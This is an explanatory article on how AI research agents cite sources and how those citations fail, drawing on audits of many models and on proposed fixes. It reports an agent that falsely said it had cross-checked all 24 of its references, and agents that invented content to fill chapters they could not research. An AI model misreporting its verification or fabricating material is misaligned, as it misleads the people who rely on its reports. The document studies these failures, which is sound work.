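# Evaluating autonomous research agents on source reliability and citation fidelity

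## How research agents write cited reports and how their citations fail

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. It runs on a large language model, as chatbots do, but works for longer and with little human direction. Du, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose *DeepResearch Bench* tests such agents on 100 expert-written research tasks, say the agents compress hours of desk research into minutes. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised a report built from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes.

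Readers of such a report rely on its citations instead of repeating the search. A cited source may not exist, may not say what the report attributes to it, or may say it and be wrong. Citation fidelity is whether the cited sources exist and say what the report attributes to them. Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted on the point for which the report cites it.

### From question to report

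*Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's product documentation, contrasts an ordinary model, which just generates an answer, with an agent that plans, searches and reads in repeated cycles before it writes. For a typical question, the agent runs about 80 searches and takes in around 250,000 tokens (fragments of words). A more thorough version may run 160 searches and take in 900,000 tokens.

The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides a research agent's work into four parts. Planning splits the question into smaller ones, either all at once or one after another so that each answer can shape the next search. Information acquisition covers searching, opening pages and filtering out what looks irrelevant. Memory management means choosing what to keep, because a model can only work with a limited amount of text at a time. Answer generation turns what remains into a cited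 report.

These systems summarise so much because their memory is limited. Anthropic wrote that "the essence of search is compression" in an account of its own research agent, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In that agent, several sub-agents read in parallel, and each passes a condensed version of its findings to a lead agent.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems of this type and found the same roles in each. A search engine fetches pages, a "searcher" shortens them into summaries and snippets, a "researcher" turns those into notes with citations, and an "orchestrator" assembles the notes into the final report. One of the systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, gets its first summary from the search service, which returns a short answer covering its top three results. Another, MS-Agent, has a small model summarise each page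 separately, using only the first 50,000 characters. The orchestrator therefore usually writes from notes on summaries of pages, a process that Hirsch and colleagues compare to a game of telephone.

Suppose a published trial found that smart thermostats cut gas use by 8% over one winter in 412 detached houses.

- The searcher's summary reads: "A trial in 412 houses found that smart thermostats cut winter gas use by 8%."
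- The researcher's note reads: "Smart thermostats cut gas use by 8%", with a link to the trial.
- The report reads: "Smart thermostats cut household energy bills by 8%", with the same link.

Although each rewrite looks like ordinary editing, the trial measured only gas use, in one type of house and in one season. It did not measure bills, which also include electricity and fixed charges.

Hirsch and colleagues traced such chains through AI-Q. In one, the search service wrote in its summary that a new US Space Force office would feed its tracking data into shared databases, but none of the summarised pages mentioned this commitment. The researcher agent repeated the claim and added links to real articles. The orchestrator then condensed the note fairly accurately, so the invented claim reached the reader with three real links attached. In another chain, the researcher agent made up an entire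 procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands, and cited the official manual. The orchestrator reduced this to one vague sentence with the same citation, which made the invention harder to spot. Most of the stages the team tested made frequent mistakes, though those that summarise a single document were the main exceptions.

Citations pass through the same steps as the claims, but systems handle them differently. Some produce citations while writing and others add them afterwards, according to Onweller, Lumer and colleagues' *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). Anthropic's agent has a separate sub-agent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. The system in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) tags each piece of evidence with a code computed from its web address, and the tag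 stays with the evidence throughout the process. The tag ensures only that the citation leads to the page the evidence came from. The cited sentence can still say something that page doesn't support, as the thermostat sentence did.

### How citations fail

The thermostat claim can go wrong in seven ways, and no single check catches them all.

| Failure | What the report does | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
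| Fabricated reference | Cites a thermostat study or web page that never existed | Searching bibliographic indexes for the title, or a web archive for the address |
| Stale link | Cites the trial's web page, which the university has since removed | Opening the link, then looking for an archived copy |
| Bibliographic error | Cites the real trial with the wrong year or a wrong co-author | Comparing the reference with the index record, field by field |
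| Misattribution | Cites the real trial for a claim about energy bills | Reading the source against the sentence |
| Secondary citation | Cites a news article that repeats the trial's result | Following the claim back to where it originated |
| Missing citation | States the 8% figure with no source | Going through the report's sentences one by one |
| Faithful citation of an unreliable source | Accurately repeats a figure from a manufacturer's sales page | Judging the source itself |

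For academic papers, fabrication is usually the easiest citation failure to establish. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for every title. They treated a similarity of 90% or more as a possible match and reviewed each one by hand, since two different papers can have nearly identical titles. A real but unindexed paper could still be counted as fabricated.

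Web addresses are harder to check because a failed request doesn't show whether the page ever existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) first requested each page. If the request failed, they looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it didn't. This method can mislabel a stale link as fabricated if the archive never saved the page, and it can miss a fabricated link because some websites return a page for any address. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Stale links call for a fresher search index, while fabricated links call for a system that cites only pages it has retrieved.

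Some references mix correct and invented details. Topaz and colleagues found that models often gave the right title, journal, year and first author but invented the other authors. They counted such a reference as a real paper with faulty details. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study of mental health references, accepted a reference as genuine only if a real publication closely matched both its title and its authors. A reference with four invented co-authors could therefore count as real in the first study and fabricated in the second, which matters when comparing their fabrication rates.

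Simple checks miss misattribution. Onweller and colleagues apply three tests to each citation: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the claim's specific facts. The sentence about energy bills passes the first two tests, since the link works and the trial is about thermostats and household energy. Only the third test catches the error. A report can also cite the wrong source for a correct number. In one of the AI-Q chains, figures on pension funds' infrastructure holdings came from several documents, but the note cited only an OECD report that did not support them.

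All three tests check existing citations, so they can't detect a missing one. To find it, a reviewer has to start from the report's sentences and check whether each one that needs a citation has one. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, a researcher agent's note quoted a sentence from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and linked to the letter, but the orchestrator paraphrased the sentence and dropped the link.

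Secondary citation usually passes every test, since the news article does report the 8%. But the reader has to rely on the journalist having read the trial properly. And if ten articles report the same trial, a report that cites several of them appears to have several pieces of evidence when it has one.

A citation to a manufacturer's sales page may be unreliable even when the link works, the page is on topic and the figure matches exactly. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that its agent "may struggle with distinguishing authoritative information from rumors", and in February 2026 it began letting users restrict searches to sites they trust. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* tells customers to check the citations to make sure that the sources are reputable. Both measures leave at least part of the judgement to the reader. Readers need criteria for judging where a source comes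 from and what its author could have known, and they can't get these criteria by comparing a sentence with a web page.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers usually summarise a report's citations with two percentages. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined both for early AI search engines.

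Take a report with 20 sentences that need a citation. For 12 of them, the cited sources support the sentence, so recall is 12/20, or 60%. The same report contains 25 citations, of which 18 support their sentences, so precision is 18/25, or 72%. Recall counts sentences and precision counts citations, which is why the two can differ so much. Liu and colleagues also combine them into a single score, the harmonic mean:

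2 × 0.72 × 0.60 / (0.72 + 0.60) ≈ 0.65

Recall or precision alone is easy to inflate. An agent that attached every page on the internet to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Liu and colleagues give a milder example, in which three sentences have eight citations. The sources fully support all three sentences, but only three of the eight citations contribute, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. An agent can also inflate precision by citing sources only for the sentence it is most sure they support. In a report with 20 sentences that need a citation, that gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%.

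Some citations support only part of a sentence. If a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, one source may support the claim about heart health and another the claim about cholesterol. Liu and colleagues count both citations as successes only if together they support the whole sentence and no single citation on the sentence does so alone. Precision is then (F + P) / N, where F is the number of citations that fully support their sentence, P is the number of partial citations that meet this condition, and N is the total number of citations.

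These definitions leave room for choices that change the scores. Liu and colleagues require a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". Hirsch and colleagues exempt transitions, summaries and inferences drawn from what the report has already established. If five of the eight unsupported sentences in the example were summaries, the exemption would raise recall for the same report from 12/20 to 12/15, or from 60% to 80%. Studies also differ on which sentences a citation covers. Liu and colleagues credit it only to the sentence in which it appears, while Onweller and colleagues extend a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it. The standard for support varies too. Liu and colleagues require the source to back all the information in the sentence, whereas Hirsch and colleagues instruct their automated judge, the language model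 that does the scoring, to require "most" of it.

Neither measure accounts for where a claim originated or whether its source is reliable, so a report made up entirely of accurate quotations from sales brochures could score 100% on both.

### Memory, search and agents

Published error rates for AI citations range from a few per cent to more than half, partly because the studies tested different kinds of system.

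A language model without web access writes references based on patterns in its training text. Topaz and colleagues tested this by giving 26 models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asking for the missing reference in full. Across all models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

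A model with search looks something up before it answers and cites what it finds, while a research agent goes through many rounds of searching and rewriting. Rao and colleagues compared 2025 products of both kinds on research questions. They found that 4.8% of the links from eight models with search were fabricated, compared with 10.7% of the links from two research agents.

The data are too thin to conclude that agents invent links twice as often as search models. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a fabrication rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models. The two agents' rates differ by more than the average difference between agents and search models.

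These rates also don't show that an agent is five times as trustworthy as a model working from memory. Topaz and colleagues counted academic references, while Rao and colleagues counted web links, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Neither study tested whether real sources supported the claims attached to them, and an agent that rarely fabricates sources could still often cite real ones for claims they don't support.

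Consumer chatbots are hard to classify because the same product may browse for one answer and not for the next. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were entirely correct. It warns that earlier studies differed in browsing conditions, among other things. Fabrication also seems to depend on the length of the list. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a cardiology study, no tool fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, all after the eleventh place. The model may have filled the list from memory once its search results ran out, though the study did not establish this.

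People who study these failures disagree about what to do. Some think every citation needs checking against its source, because a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim. Others are more optimistic and see citation failures as engineering faults that developers can trace to a particular step and repair. Still others object that accurate citation is not enough without source criticism, the historian's practice of asking where a source comes from and how far to believe it. People also disagree about whether invented references are entering the published record, and whether later models then learn from them.

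## The view that every citation needs checking against its source

The argument for checking every citation is that a working link to a relevant page often fails to support the claim. In spring 2026, one of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, wrongly described the crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared the summary with the pages it cited. The links worked and the pages were about Artemis II, but they described a loop around the Moon that never enters lunar orbit.

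Even a modest error rate matters when a conclusion depends on several citations. Suppose a recommendation depends on three citations, each with a 77% chance of supporting its claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three support their claims is 0.77³, or 46%. If each citation has a 48% chance instead, the combined chance is 11%. The 77% and 48% figures come from the most direct test of the problem, which Onweller and colleagues published in May 2026.

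### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. They told the agents how to format citations and the minimum amount of searching to do. The results therefore describe models in PwC's set-up, not the research products that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages, and an automated judge ran the relevance and support tests.

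| Model | Runs that produced a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
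| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

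All 11 frontier models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance, but their support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 checks and the second-highest relevance score, yet it came tenth on support. According to the judge, at least 46% of its citations led to a page that was on the right topic but did not support the claim. A reader who only skimmed those pages would have accepted most of these citations.

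Several scoring choices affect how far the support scores can be trusted, and most of them lower the scores. For example, a link also covers the uncited sentences before it, so if an agent writes two sentences of its own commentary and then a cited fact, the page has to support all three. Another scoring method might record the first two as missing citations instead, so this rule partly moves errors from one measure to another. The rule also penalises models that put their links at the ends of paragraphs, which may explain some of the gap between companies.

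The judge gives a zero if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. The published figures don't separate these three outcomes. Counting uncertainty as failure lowers the scores, but the judge also passes claims that are merely "consistent" with the page, which raises them. The judge scores each link separately, so two links that support a sentence only in combination can both fail.

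The length of text that the judge saw could matter more. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, before testing relevance. This probably has little effect on relevance, since the top of a page usually shows what it is about. A cut could seriously affect the support test, because any evidence further down would count as absent. Onweller and colleagues mention the cut only for relevance, but their pseudocode passes the same stored page text to both tests, so it is unclear whether the support judge saw whole pages. If it didn't, the true support rates are higher than those in the table, especially where the cited source is a long report or paper.

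The sample also looks smaller than 130 questions per model. Success rates of 83.3% and 16.7% are impossible with 130 runs, but all 14 rates in the table fit 30 runs or a multiple of 30. The team reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand while calibrating it, but did not publish how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

These problems make the exact percentages doubtful. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation precision of 87.6% on questions from one of the same benchmarks, using a different agent and scoring prompt. Scoring choices are less likely to explain the gap between relevance and support, because for GPT-5.4 they would have to account for the results on nearly half of its citations.

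None of the audits in this section tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may not do better. In PwC's test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet improved by 7 points from one version to the next.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether letting an agent search more improves its citations. They varied the limit on tool calls (searches, page visits and similar actions) from 2 to 150 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. As the limit rose, fewer citations supported the claims they were attached to, although the rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92%.

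| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The two models' scores fell by an average of 42 percentage points, but the decline was uneven. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest came between 100 and 150. Its score fell by only 9 points between 10 and 100 calls. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell more steadily and levelled off after 50 calls.

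The starting scores may rest on very few citations. The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, and 78.6% could be 11 supported citations out of 14, while 80% could be 4 out of 5. The results also fit poorly with the main comparison, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any depth above two calls in this experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, lower than at any depth. Because scores differ this much between runs, a single low score, such as GPT-5.4's 16.7%, is weak evidence.

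Even if the decline is real, it could have causes other than confusion between sources. An agent that has made two searches may write a short report with a few simple claims. After 150 searches it can write about details, and a sentence with three figures and a date can be wrong in more ways than a general statement. A fair test would compare claims of equal difficulty.

More searching can still improve the report as a whole. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, reports a rank correlation of 0.76 between steps taken and score across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63.4%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and scored 37.1%. These are different models, so the number of steps may not explain the gap in scores. The benchmark also rewards complete and correct answers, not just traceable sources, whereas PwC's support test checks only individual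 citations. An agent that searches longer could therefore answer more of the question and also misattribute more of what it writes.

### How other audits measure the problem

Other audits also find real sources attached to claims they don't support, but their rates vary widely with what they count.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested nine search and research systems in August 2025. Their 303 questions comprised 168 on public controversies and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They turned complaints from an earlier study of users into eight measures:

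- whether an answer to a debate question is one-sided
- whether it is both one-sided and highly confident
- the share of statements relevant to the question
- the share of listed sources that the answer never cites
- the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports
- the share of listed sources needed to support the answer
- citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision
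- citation thoroughness, the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes

The method compares two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other records which sources support it. In the team's worked example, an answer makes seven citations, four of which match the support grid, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support grid contains ten correct pairings, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. By comparing the grids, an evaluator can also tell a statement that cites the wrong source from one that no source supports.

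| System | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

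Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. The lower figure seems to come from their text, which gives Gemini 40.3%, but their table gives 50.3%. GPT-5's ordinary web search did worse than any of the research agents. You.com's agent listed an average of 57 sources and left about two thirds of them uncited, while GPT-5's agent listed 18 and cited them all.

Some of the figures for unsupported statements are hard to believe. An average Perplexity answer had about 30 statements, of which the judge called about seven relevant. If 97.5% of those lacked support, most answers had no supported relevant statements. Yet the answers averaged about six citations each, and the judge accepted 58% of them. For both figures to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements the judge considered irrelevant. The citation accuracy figures seem more reliable,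 though the judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately with human ones, at 0.62.

The results on debate questions show a problem that checking citations can't catch, because every citation in a one-sided answer can be accurate. An answer counts as one-sided if it lacks statements either for or against the proposition, so a single opposing point is enough to avoid the label. But the questions invite one-sided answers. One asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and an agent that lists only reasons has done what the user asked.

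In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three models with publicly available weights, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, access to ten research databases and asked them unsolved biomedical questions. Because these questions had no known answer, the models couldn't reproduce an expected source. Only about 35 (0.7%) of their 4,863 citations to medical papers and trial records had identifiers that did not exist. But of the 4,649 real citations checked for support, 15.9% did not support the claim at all according to a GLM-5.1 judge, and 10.6% according to a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7.

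In one answer, an agent wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited an article by its number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but the PubMed number belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

These rates count only complete failures, which is partly why they look much better than PwC's. The GLM judge rated another 46.7% of citations as supporting their claim only in part, leaving 37.4% with full support. Claude Opus 4.7's ratings imply full support for about 61%. Both results are close to PwC's range for frontier models. Jeong's judges were usually given only the title and abstract, so the body of the paper may have fully supported some claims rated as partly supported. On a subset of 149 citations, using the full text hardly changed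 the rate of complete failures, at 16.1%.

A small human check partly supports the judges' verdicts. A non-expert who hadn't seen those verdicts reviewed 50 citations, which Jeong had chosen to include many suspected errors and disagreements. The reviewer rejected 6, the GLM judge 18 and Claude 11. Both judges had also rejected five of the reviewer's six, so the blatant errors are real. On the borderline cases, the judges may be too strict, or the reviewer may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic.

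The widely repeated figure that one in nine claims lacks support comes from a study of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues. They entered 55,393 trending searches into Google in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 separate claims and found 11.0% unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. A human review of 100 of the judge's verdicts found 98 correct.

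Xu and colleagues compared each claim with all the cited pages together. A claim with the wrong link still passed if any other cited page supported it, so their figure is weak evidence of how often individual links are right. They also tested short search summaries rather than research reports.

The 11.0% may overstate the problem in other ways. The team did not collect social media posts or videos, which many overviews cite. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather searches also inflated the 11.0%, because forecasts had changed by the time the team saved the pages. Fewer than half of the claims in the "Climate" category passed, mostly for this reason.

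Two of these audits help explain why advocates want every citation checked, not just the suspicious ones. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they matched the claims citing them. Jeong found no detectable link between wrong-paper citations and whether the answer otherwise appeared well grounded. Reputable sources and a careful-looking answer therefore do little to help readers find bad citations.

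Hand-checking has found worse citations than any of the automated audits, though in a small and poorly documented sample. In On Line Opinion's *Not wrong. Just untraceable* (2026), Amartya Kumar describes checking 194 citations in 30 AI-generated briefings with a colleague at the Oryx Centre. They verified 50, found 95 broken and 17 that said something different from the claim, and could not settle 31. The remaining citation had no link. Of the 67 citations with a real source that the checkers could judge, 17 (25%) did not support the claim. The number of broken citations is far higher than in PwC's test, and Kumar doesn't name the tools that produced the briefings.

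Kumar worries most about the 31 unsettled citations, because they look the same as verified ones and others may repeat them. He proposes publishing a verdict beside each claim, including "not established" where the checker could not decide.

Checking every citation could take longer than the research itself. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, GPT-5's deep research reports averaged about 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, or roughly 200 citations per report. At two minutes per citation, checking them would take more than six hours. A more practical rule is to check every citation that a decision depends on and treat the rest as unverified. Kumar comes close to this rule when he says that a decision usually rests on one crucial claim.

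### Why agents cite the wrong source

Onweller and colleagues hypothesize that models conflate facts when they combine many passages, which they call "attention dilution". With more material, a model has more chances to cite one page for a fact that came from another. Their search-depth experiment is consistent with this hypothesis, but they did not vary the number of passages while keeping the claims the same.

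*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) includes a conversation in which GPT-5.2 conflated two papers. A user asked about "Cash for Clunkers", an American car-scrapping scheme, and linked to a paper that the model couldn't open. The model wrote an analysis from other sources, probably including a paper by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer. When the user later supplied the linked paper, by Mian and Sufi, the model summarised it but credited it to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer.

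The error rates that Hirsch and colleagues measured at each stage are the closest test of the idea. In AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from a single document were faulty, compared with 62.0% of sentences in summaries of several documents and 70.8% of sentences in the researcher's notes. The comparison is imperfect because copying a passage word for word leaves less room for error than writing a summary, and because AI-Q gives the note-taking to a small model.

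MS-Agent provides better evidence. Its weakest model, GPT-5 nano, summarizes single pages, and 0.9% of the sentences in those summaries contained mistakes. The stronger GPT-5 mini writes whole chapters from many notes, and 61.6% of its sentences contained mistakes, mostly statements that the notes did not support. The higher error rate in chapters can't be due to a weaker model. But GPT-5, which assembles the final report from the chapters, made mistakes in 16.8% of its sentences, so combining material doesn't always produce as many errors as it did in the chapters. A more capable model may make fewer.

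Hirsch and colleagues also gave AI-Q's final writer extracts, each taken from a single source, instead of the researcher's notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% on 50 questions, with standard errors of 3.0 and 2.0 points. The conflation hypothesis predicts this improvement, but the change also removed a round of rewriting, so the improvement could have come from less mixing of sources, less rewriting, or both.

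Another explanation is that models decide what to cite partly separately from what to write. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. They asked it simple factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's decision to add a citation. The signals at the repeated name, "Uganda", strongly affected that decision, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. The model's internal representation of the answer had less effect.

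van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document. They could also control the behaviour. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. If larger models use a similar shortcut, they would tend to cite pages that mention the right people and places whether or not those pages support the claim. That would produce the high relevance and low support in PwC's results. The experiment mostly used one small model and one document at a time, however, so it says little about an agent with a hundred pages to choose from.

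Some of the errors in medicine may come from models citing from memory. On Jeong's main question set, the three models answered between 20% and 31% of questions without using any tool, so any citations in those answers must have come from memory. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, so a misremembered number will often belong to another real article. An auditor would then record a real citation to the wrong paper, although the model had in effect invented the reference. The errors in the eye study could have arisen this way, without the model mixing up passages.

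These explanations suggest different remedies. Giving the writer fewer passages at a time should help if conflation is the main cause, but would do little about name matching. For citations from memory, as for fabricated links, the remedy is to let the system cite only what it has retrieved. To separate conflation from the other causes, researchers could have a model report the same facts in a report of fixed length when given 1, 10 and 100 pages.

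## The view that citation failures can be traced and repaired

Some researchers treat citation failures as engineering faults whose causes developers can find and remove. Their best result is a reduction in dead links, which fell from 16.0% to 0.6% of GPT-5.1's citations when Rao and colleagues gave the model an 83-line link-checking program. Repairs for misattribution have achieved less so far, but experiments have begun to show which steps cause it.

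### Why models invent references

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and an invented reference can fit the patterns it has learned as well as a real one. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this training favours plausible text over accurate text. Later training can make the problem worse by rewarding a confident answer over "I don't know".

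*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4.1 recommended computer science papers, it was more accurate for papers with more citations. Above about 1,000 citations, it reproduced a paper's details almost word for word. It did much worse on obscure papers, partly because the required output format had no way to mark information as unknown.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found a similar pattern in 69,557 references from ten models without web search, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When a prompt asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the references matched no indexed publication, compared with 55.0% when it asked for classic ones. The failure rate was 50.1% in structural engineering and 26.6% in AI and language processing, where researchers post much of their work online.

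Naser also argues that asking models for citations causes them to fabricate references, because the models gave no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows only that the models followed instructions.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that a model working from memory can't reliably distinguish recalled information from fabricated information. The study traces errors in particular citation fields, such as author or year, to specific neurons. If the method works across models, software could flag a doubtful co-author as the model generates the name. Earlier research gives some reason for caution, since internal signals of truthfulness often transferred poorly between datasets.

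Research agents also sometimes invent things because they can't find what the task demands. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, and used about 1,000 reports to develop a classification of failures. Language models proposed the categories, and the team refined them into 14 with the help of human experts.

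| Stage | Share of failures | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 28.1% | Shallow analysis (11.1%), misunderstood request (10.6%), rigid plan (5.6%), narrow scope (0.9%) |
| Retrieval | 33.1% | Too little outside information (16.3%), no verification (8.7%), sources poorly combined (2.9%), strong and weak evidence presented alike (2.9%), retrieved information poorly used (2.3%) |
| Writing | 38.8% | Fabricated content (19.0%), wrong style or format (10.7%), lack of rigour (4.3%), padding (2.5%), poor structure (2.3%) |

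Fabricated content, which includes invented data, methods and references, is the largest category. It makes up 19.0% of all failures, which is different from the share of reports that contained fabrications. In one report, the model Kimi K2 credited the investor Duan Yongping with an audited return of 30.2% a year over two decades. Zhang and colleagues think the model made this up, because a private investor's detailed results are rarely public.

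Agents tended to fabricate when they had too little outside information. Perplexity's agent, for example, planned a review based on bibliographic databases, could not access them, and filled the planned chapters anyway. An obvious remedy is to let an agent leave a chapter out and explain why. Fabrication may be less common in ordinary use than in FINDER, though, because some FINDER tasks require work that a web-searching agent can't do, such as incorporating interviews with experts.

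One of the verification failures shows why an agent's assurances are unreliable. In a report on AI psychotherapy, the agent listed 24 references and stated that it had cross-checked all of them. Several led to missing or non-existent records, which a link check would have caught. Others were real reviews and commentaries, which a link check would have passed even though the user had asked for original research only.

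### Copying references and comparing models

The most direct remedy for garbled references is to stop the model from writing them. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built a tool in which the model finds the right record in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and passes on its identifier. A program then copies the reference from the database straight into a file, so the model can't alter the authors, title or page numbers.

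Szeider tested the tool by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With ordinary web search, the model produced a perfect reference 28.2% of the time. The rate rose to 47.1% when the model searched DBLP but wrote out the references itself, and to 82.7% when the references were copied directly from DBLP. Web search also produced wrong details in 6.7% of the references. In one, the model replaced the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad with a "Manal Abu Hammad". Neither database method produced such errors.

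Some descriptions fit several papers, so direct copying still gave the wrong paper 15.7% of the time, little better than web search at 18.6%. The test also favoured the tool, since Szeider drew all 104 papers from DBLP itself. No comparable database exists for books, news articles or most of the web.

Another approach is to ask several models the same question and keep only the references they agree on. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched an indexed paper. The rate rose to 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more.

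Agreement among models helps because they have learned from many of the same real papers but tend to invent different false ones. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of naming a particular real paper and a 1% chance of producing a particular invented title. If their answers are independent, the chance that all three name the real paper is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three produce the invented title is 0.01³, or one in a million. The real paper is 30 times as likely as the invented one to appear in a single list, but 27,000 times as likely to appear in all three.

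The drawback, by the same calculation, is that the three models would fail to agree on that real paper 97% of the time. The papers that pass the filter will mostly be famous ones. Even before filtering, the median verified reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. The filter would remove much of the work that a researcher looking for neglected papers wants to find.

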